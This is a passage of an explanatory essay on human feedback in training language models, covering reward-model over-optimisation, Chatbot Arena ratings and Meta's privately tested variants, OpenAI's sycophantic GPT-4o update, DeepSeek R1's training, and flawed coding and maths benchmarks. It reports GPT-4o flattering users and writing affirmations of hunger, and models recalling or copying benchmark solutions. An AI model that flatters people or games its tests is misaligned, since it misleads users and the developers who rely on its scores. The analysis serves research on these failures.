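HelpSteer, which was rated by people, did worse than the general datasets that relied mainly on AI labels. This is weak evidence against human labels, because HelpSteer is also much smaller and has more badly written prompts. In addition, the benchmarks are mostly tasks with a correct answer, while human preferences are most useful for tasks without one.

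The gains depended on what the data covered. Training on the code dataset raised Llama's score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55.0 to 45.1.

Djuhera and colleagues also scored the pairs with an independent reward model. In the four datasets not devoted to code, its scores contradicted 20–30% of the labels. The reward model may have been wrong in many of these cases, and some pairs were nearly identical. But removing doubtful and redundant pairs seemed to help. They combined selected pairs from all five datasets into a mixture 30% smaller than Tülu 3's, and it did better on key benchmarks.

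### What careful human checking adds

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether human judgement still matters. The Skywork AI researchers wanted to train better reward models, so they gathered tens of millions of preference pairs from more than 40 public sources.

A reward model trained on 12 million extra unchecked pairs did no better than the original model. When the pairs were filtered first, scores rose steadily as more were added.

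In a comparison of filtering methods over a single round of the process, having language models check the labels raised the average score on reward model benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Having people check them raised it by 2.3 points, the largest gain of any step. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already checked added another 0.9 points.

What the people had to work with mattered a great deal:

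| How people checked the labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 71.0 |
| They saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| They also saw notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| They also followed a strict procedure, with search engines and language models to help | 74.2 |

The first kind of checking is close to what most preference labellers have done since 2019, and it raised the score by only 0.4 points. Each row used a different set of pairs, which alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain may not be real. The 3.2-point gain in the last row is much more convincing. There, annotators had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, and were responsible for the final decision.

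"Human curation" here therefore means people working with language models, which also wrote the first draft of the notes. People checked a relatively small set over eight rounds and didn't read most of the final dataset. Language models and reward models that had learned from those checks then selected most of its 26 million pairs. As with the web filters in DataComp-LM, a limited number of human decisions determined how software treated millions of examples.

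The experiment covers only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. It also measures reward models rather than assistants. Liu and colleagues show that a higher score on the most popular reward model benchmark often doesn't mean higher scores on others, so a 3-point gain may not mean a noticeably better chatbot.

### Quantity, care and unpublished data

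Care has repeatedly mattered more than quantity in these experiments, but more examples still help when they are good and cover something new, as with mathematics problems, safety examples and Skywork's filtered pairs.

The total amount of human labelling an assistant needs is much harder to estimate. Developers can now build a capable open assistant with little new labelling, but only because they can copy or consult models that OpenAI and others have already trained on human judgements. Nobody has published an experiment measuring how many human labels a current model would need to perform as well if it were trained without any AI-written answers or AI judges.

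Companies' own publications don't settle the question either. *Decoding Alignment* surveyed Anthropic's publications and found about 160,000 comparisons released in 2022. A year later, Anthropic said it had added some non-English human feedback for Claude 2, but didn't say how much. The survey found no figures for later Claude models.

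## Human preference used as a score, in Chatbot Arena and GPT-4o

Meta's reward models put Llama 2-Chat further ahead of ChatGPT than human raters did. Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat to score well with these reward models, so their scores were hardly a fair comparison. This is an example of **Goodhart's law**. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the law in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975, and the usual wording dates from 1996. For instance, if a school pays mathematics teachers according to their pupils' exam marks, the teachers have a reason to drill past papers, and marks may rise without the pupils getting better at mathematics.

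### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers had often noticed the effect in RLHF, but measuring it took more human labels than they could afford. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for people.

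They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The simpler of their two methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how hard they were optimising, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's penalty. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is

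$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the average gold score followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the improvement in the gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. A larger $\beta$ makes the score turn down sooner. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, with scores in standard deviations. Best-of-$n$ sampling would then give these results:

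| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The selected answer gets better until there are about 150 to choose from, and then it gets worse. The proxy's score keeps rising, so someone who looked only at that score would keep adding more answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula still fitted, which is better evidence for it than a fit to the data used to choose it.

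Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the proxy and gold scores diverge. The first is noise. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error, the highest-scoring answer owes part of its score to luck. When the error varies as much as the quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. But this simple kind of noise would only slow the improvement, and the gold score fell. They attribute the fall mostly to the second reason, which is that reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar answers, the problem InstructGPT's penalty was meant to limit. For example, if longer answers were always better in a proxy's training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after length has stopped helping.

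One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy scored a sponge highest among ten answers and a tornado highest among 100, but the gold model scored the tornado much lower than the sponge. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model scored that above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, but this one also shows that the gold model was bad at scoring answers to riddles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

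Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training a proxy four times on the same comparisons made no difference. In their set-up, a penalty like InstructGPT's had the same effect as stopping early and no further benefit, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. They also calculated that dividing the optimisation into $k$ rounds, with fresh labels for each, should add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. They did not test this prediction, but it supports collecting comparisons in batches, as Meta did every week.

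Training directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that do this, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

How much more labels help is clearer from a recent follow-up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

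$$\sqrt{\min(K,\ \ln M)}$$

Harder optimisation therefore helps only until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$, and after that developers need more labels. The returns from more labels diminish quickly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 10,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The formula closely fitted the results of Aouad and colleagues, although a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxies. They used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so they were really varying the number of prompts, from 2 to 1,000. That fits the finding for Tülu 3 that new prompts help more than extra pairs of answers to old ones.

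### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena publishes the best-known score built from human preferences, whereas reward models are private. University researchers, mostly at Berkeley, opened the website in April 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

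Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that InstructGPT's reward model used, but with one score for each language model instead of one for each answer. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A model rated 1,400 should win about 64% of its decisive votes against a model rated 1,300. With a lead of 10 points it should win about 51%.

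Arena has two advantages over a fixed test. Nobody can leak the questions in advance, because visitors make them up, and the questions cover whatever people want to ask. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements. But the average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so the votes mostly reflect first impressions. Visitors also seldom have a reason to check whether an answer is true.

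### Llama 4 and the private variants

Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Willison quotes the launch message, which gave an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Meta released a different version of Maverick for download.

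Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators complained in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid this, and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental".

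The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the launch, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year. A company could see every variant's score and publish only the model it liked best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome, as do Arena's operators, who replied to them.

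To measure how much choosing the best of several variants raises a score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. In simulations, choosing the best of ten variants added about 100 points, though elsewhere they report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants.

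Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate against an otherwise equal model by less than two percentage points. It also said that the uncertainty ranges for the two identical entries overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

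The operators' better argument is that new votes come in after a model's release and soon correct a lucky score. But new votes won't correct for a model being tailored to voters' tastes. If a company tries 27 styles and voters prefer the one with the most emoticons, they will probably go on preferring it. The operators think it is good that Arena helps companies find their best models, which is fair if a company wants to satisfy voters' preferences. Willison objected that private selection encourages companies to game the ranking and hides useful information about their other attempts.

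The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that, by taking part in contests, OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure rises to 38.6%, close to Arena's, when fully open-source models are included.

Arena data may be valuable for training. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the training budget fixed and raised the share of Arena data from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. The experiment does show that a model can get much better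 at Arena's kind of question without improving much elsewhere.

LMArena (2025) had changed several rules by September. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It also lists retired models publicly, logs changes to its methods and states that any developer may test several variants. But it did not adopt the critics' main proposal, to publish the score of every variant.

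### Voters who became harder to please

Voters could change even if no company tried to influence the votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Among 14 pairs that visitors compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for every pair. The ranking was much steadier, and the stronger model of a pair won the same share of decisive votes throughout the 2024 data.

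The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. This trend remained after Chen and colleagues allowed for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty, and it also appeared among easy English prompts. The published data doesn't include the text of the prompts, so harder questions might still explain some of the trend, but the most likely explanation is that people had got used to better models.

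Developers therefore get a more stable measure by asking people which answer is better than by asking whether an answer is good. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat window rates a single answer. Chen and colleagues found that they could remove most of the drift by having people judge some unchanged models in the same period, but a company that only counts thumbs has no such reference.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

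In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the chatbot **sycophantic**. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking people's approval by exploiting quirks in how they judge answers, rather than by giving better ones. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

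OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and chooses how much weight each one gets. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward signal, but a made-up example shows how a modest change in them can reverse what the model learns. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the main signal and raises it by 2 points on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the reward by 0.4. If they make up 40%, flattery raises the reward by 0.2, and training will produce more flattery.

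Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in three relevant ways:

- Its offline tests, which cover abilities such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model, and their ratings, comparisons and usage suggested that they liked it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some of them said it felt slightly off.

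OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and had not told its testers to look for it, although staff had been discussing the risk. It gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

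OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the company must have known it didn't want a flattering chatbot. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

The metric was part of the problem. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concluded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only the reaction to a single answer, and someone may enjoy one flattering answer but dislike a chatbot that flatters them every day. The A/B test had the same weakness because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to earn those ratings would do well on it, so the test was not an independent check on the training.

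Before GPT-4o's release, testers noticed a problem that the scores had missed, as people had with the copying summaries of 2019, so too little human inspection is a less accurate diagnosis. The testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong but had not identified it as sycophancy, and that was a weak reason to overrule favourable results from real users. More testers might have found clearer examples, but OpenAI would still have had to give their opinion more weight than the scores.

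The evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish results from training the same update without the thumbs signal. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible main cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy it produced.

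OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. It also committed to blocking a launch if testers judge that the model's behaviour is a problem, even when the A/B results look good. This commitment does more than the new tests to guard against faults that nobody has yet thought to measure, but it depends on managers being willing to delay a product that users seem to like.

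## Reasoning models and the people who write their tests

The thumbs-up signal rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing people, and a pleasing answer can be wrong. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this by using a program to compare an answer with a known result or to run the code and test whether it works. A reward based on such a check is a **verifiable reward**. Developers use these rewards to train **reasoning models**, which write out their working, often thousands of words long, before they answer.

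OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 but said little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its method in detail.

### How R1-Zero learned

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network that had only learned to continue text. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate, just an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards. Training then repeated four steps:

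1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. (A separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places is left out here.)
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. The training algorithm makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. It limits the size of each change and, as with InstructGPT, penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version.

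The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and it writes only four answers: 47, 53, 53 and 46. The correct answer is 47, because 33 of the numbers are divisible by 3 and 20 by 5, but six are divisible by both and must be counted only once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

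Later in training, the model may get this question right three times out of four. Each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly than a routine one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek calls this algorithm GRPO. PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs a second network of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. Guo and colleagues found that PPO did nearly as well as GRPO on mathematics when they tuned it carefully, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to use.

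R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The reward didn't depend on whether the model checked its work, but its answers were presumably correct more often when it did.

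People still intervened in a few ways. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The word "wait" became common at about the same time, so the longer limit may have contributed to that too.

R1-Zero may have seen AIME 2024 questions before this training, because the exam took place early that year and the training text of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, ran to July. Guo and colleagues removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but they acknowledge that their filter can't catch paraphrases. Leaked questions can't explain most of R1-Zero's ability, though, because it scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after July, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base.

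### What people added to make R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. A correct answer received the same reward however confusing the reasoning was. The model was also weak at writing and other tasks that a program can't check.

To make R1, Guo and colleagues began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They generated solutions with R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The researchers say they did this mainly to make a better product. They warn that the conversational style, with its frequent "I", may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

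They trained the base model on these examples and then used reinforcement learning again, with a small extra reward for staying in one language. In a separate test on a smaller model, that reward slightly lowered coding scores. They kept the reward because people prefer readable answers.

The researchers used the resulting model to generate solutions to reasoning problems and kept about 600,000 with correct answers. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, many of them reused from their earlier chat model, and trained the base model on the whole collection. A final round of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards with preference-based rewards like those used for InstructGPT.

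These are some of the scores at each stage, in per cent:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After the opening examples | After more reinforcement learning | After the 800,000 examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
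| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The human work mostly improved how well the model followed instructions and handled open-ended requests. R1 is only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME, and worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. That fits the purpose of the changes. But the stages differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show which change lowered those two scores.

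The model in the fourth column of scores was trained from the base model only by imitating the 800,000 examples, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME. Training on a selection of good solutions found by reinforcement learning can apparently pass on most of the benefit. This still differs from training on demonstrations written by people, because the selected solutions came from a model.

Even the preference rewards relied heavily on a model. DeepSeek's chat model compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, using the judging instructions from the ArenaHard benchmark. R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in the last stage, but the gain is less impressive because the reward came from the same instructions. Votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena are better evidence. A week after R1's release, they put it in a tie for first place when the operators adjusted for style.

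The preference rewards also went wrong, as Gao's experiments would suggest. With more training, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, so the researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

### New ability or better use of an old one

R1-Zero's training, like InstructGPT's, may have taught the model new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. Its base model had already learned from a vast amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek found that the web pages in the base model's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

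*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its metric, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 80% of the time and the other never. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 40% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

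Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

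Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked, and for five of the six AIME problems, though six is too few to show much. The models they tested came from open projects with fairly limited training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would produce different results.

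*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) recounts the ProRL project's argument that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. One explanation, from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that a model gets better at the separate steps of a problem and can then combine them into solutions it had never produced.

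A simple calculation shows how this could work. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the figure for each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 35% of the time. The two sides disagree partly about whether to call this a new ability, because the model can now solve whole problems it almost never solved before, but only by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do.

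Studies of what happens inside the networks haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right.

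Gains from rewards that carry no information are harder to reconcile with the idea that training teaches new skills. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Training with correct rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, by 29.1 percentage points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

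Researchers have proposed several explanations. The algorithm limits the size of each change, which may favour what the model already tends to do. This model often solved problems by writing code, which worked well. It may also have seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could supply the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found that Llama gained little or got worse. It also found that the Qwen models' starting scores depended heavily on prompt format, so part of the gain may have come from correcting an unsuitable format.

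The random-reward gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest. Results on one family of models and an old benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a particular reward taught a model to reason. R1-Zero improved on far more than one old test, so the random-reward results don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary.

The effect of training most plausibly depends on how close a problem is to what the base model can already do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that training sharpens abilities where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new ones near the limit of its competence. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) adds that learning hard problems can extend this limit but makes a model forget some easy ones. That could explain why some researchers see the range of solvable problems grow and others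 see it shrink.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 28% chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group of 16. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is under 2%, and the model will rarely learn anything from the problem. DQN had the same difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge. R1-Zero could begin improving only because pretraining, mostly on human writing, had already made some correct answers likely enough to appear.

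### Where the checks come from

In Go, one set of rules scores every possible game, so AlphaGo Zero's designers had to specify the scoring only once. But someone has to supply a correct answer for each mathematics problem and tests for each programming problem.

DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 17,000 in programming and 15,000 in logic. Many came from exams and contests, whose organisers had written the answers for human candidates. The researchers left out proofs because a program couldn't easily tell whether they were correct. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so random guessing would earn the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

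Programming contests often keep their tests secret, so DeepSeek made its own for more than 7,000 problems. A language model wrote programs to generate possible tests. The researchers then checked these tests against solutions that thousands of human contestants had submitted without knowing their work would help build tests. They discarded tests that rejected correct solutions and kept those that caught wrong ones.

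Harder tasks need a **training environment** rather than just a question and an answer. The environment combines a task, a place where the model can act and a grader that scores the result. For example, the model might receive a software project's files and a user's bug report, then edit the code and run it. The grader then runs tests to check whether the bug is fixed. DeepSeek used 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real projects, but did relatively little of this training because the tests took so long to run. People, often specialists paid by AI companies, have to choose realistic tasks and make sure the grader rewards the right result.

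Many useful answers can't be checked against a known result, but a developer can grade them with a **rubric**, a list of criteria for a good answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, with more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets.

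Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. An answer might earn 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for using plain language, but lose 6 for recommending a painkiller without asking about other medicines. An answer that tells them in plain language to call an ambulance, but also recommends the painkiller without asking anything, gets 9 of the 20 available points, or 45%. This scoring expresses doctors' judgement of what matters as a number, and someone who disagrees can point to the criterion they would change.

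A team at Scale AI used such scores for training in "Rubrics as Rewards", also from 2025. They applied GRPO to medical and scientific questions and found that rubrics worked better than asking a language model to give each answer one overall mark. A language model wrote most of the rubrics, and its rubrics were better when it had a good reference answer to work from. The medical test was HealthBench, which itself uses rubrics, so the comparison somewhat favours the team's method. Rubrics also remain a proxy, so a model can learn to satisfy every listed criterion while giving an answer that a doctor would find poor for an unlisted reason.

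### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

Companies rarely publish their training environments, so outsiders can't check them. Public coding benchmarks use similar tasks, and audits of two benchmarks show how hard such tasks are to make.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each problem pairs a user's report of a fault with the change programmers made to fix it. The fix comes with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. Other tests check that nothing else has broken. The model receives the report and the old code but not the tests.

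Some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI asked experienced developers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified, which the industry then used to measure progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the company re-examined the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of these problems, they found serious flaws in the tests, the problem description or both.

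In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool show the types of variables. The tests checked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the fault report never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests covered all three.

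The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, which are the most likely to be faulty. About 82 flawed problems would be 16% of the full 500, which is still enough to distort comparisons between the best models. If no model could solve those problems fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning recalled the software's release notes, which named a feature the hidden tests required. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some original fixes when prompted. On these problems, flawed tests favoured a model that recalled the answer over one that worked it out.

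OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

For this audit, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them, ran tests and reported to a researcher, who judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken ones. The true number could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the software hadn't flagged. On the other hand, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. That figure isn't directly comparable, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose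 tests were too lenient.

Lenient tests, which a model can pass with an incomplete fix, were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. A model that passed all of these and every sound task, but no other tasks, would score about 75–77%. The best score was 80.3%, so the best model must have passed some of the other tasks that reviewers considered broken. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original solution or found it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

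The faults all arose because the programmers had written their tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to recognise every correct solution. The tests are inherited data, like the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, but they were much less suited to their new use. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

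Similar faults could do more damage in training, where the algorithm would reinforce whatever passed. An overly strict test would penalise correct work, and a lenient one would reward the model for stopping early.

### Errors in a test by expert mathematicians

Purpose-made tests can contain many mistakes too. FrontierMath consists of original problems written by expert mathematicians, who also checked one another's work. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A program compares the model's final answer with the stored one.

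In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a new version on 12 June, after a human review. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In the most difficult group, 19 of the 50 problems needed correcting or removing.

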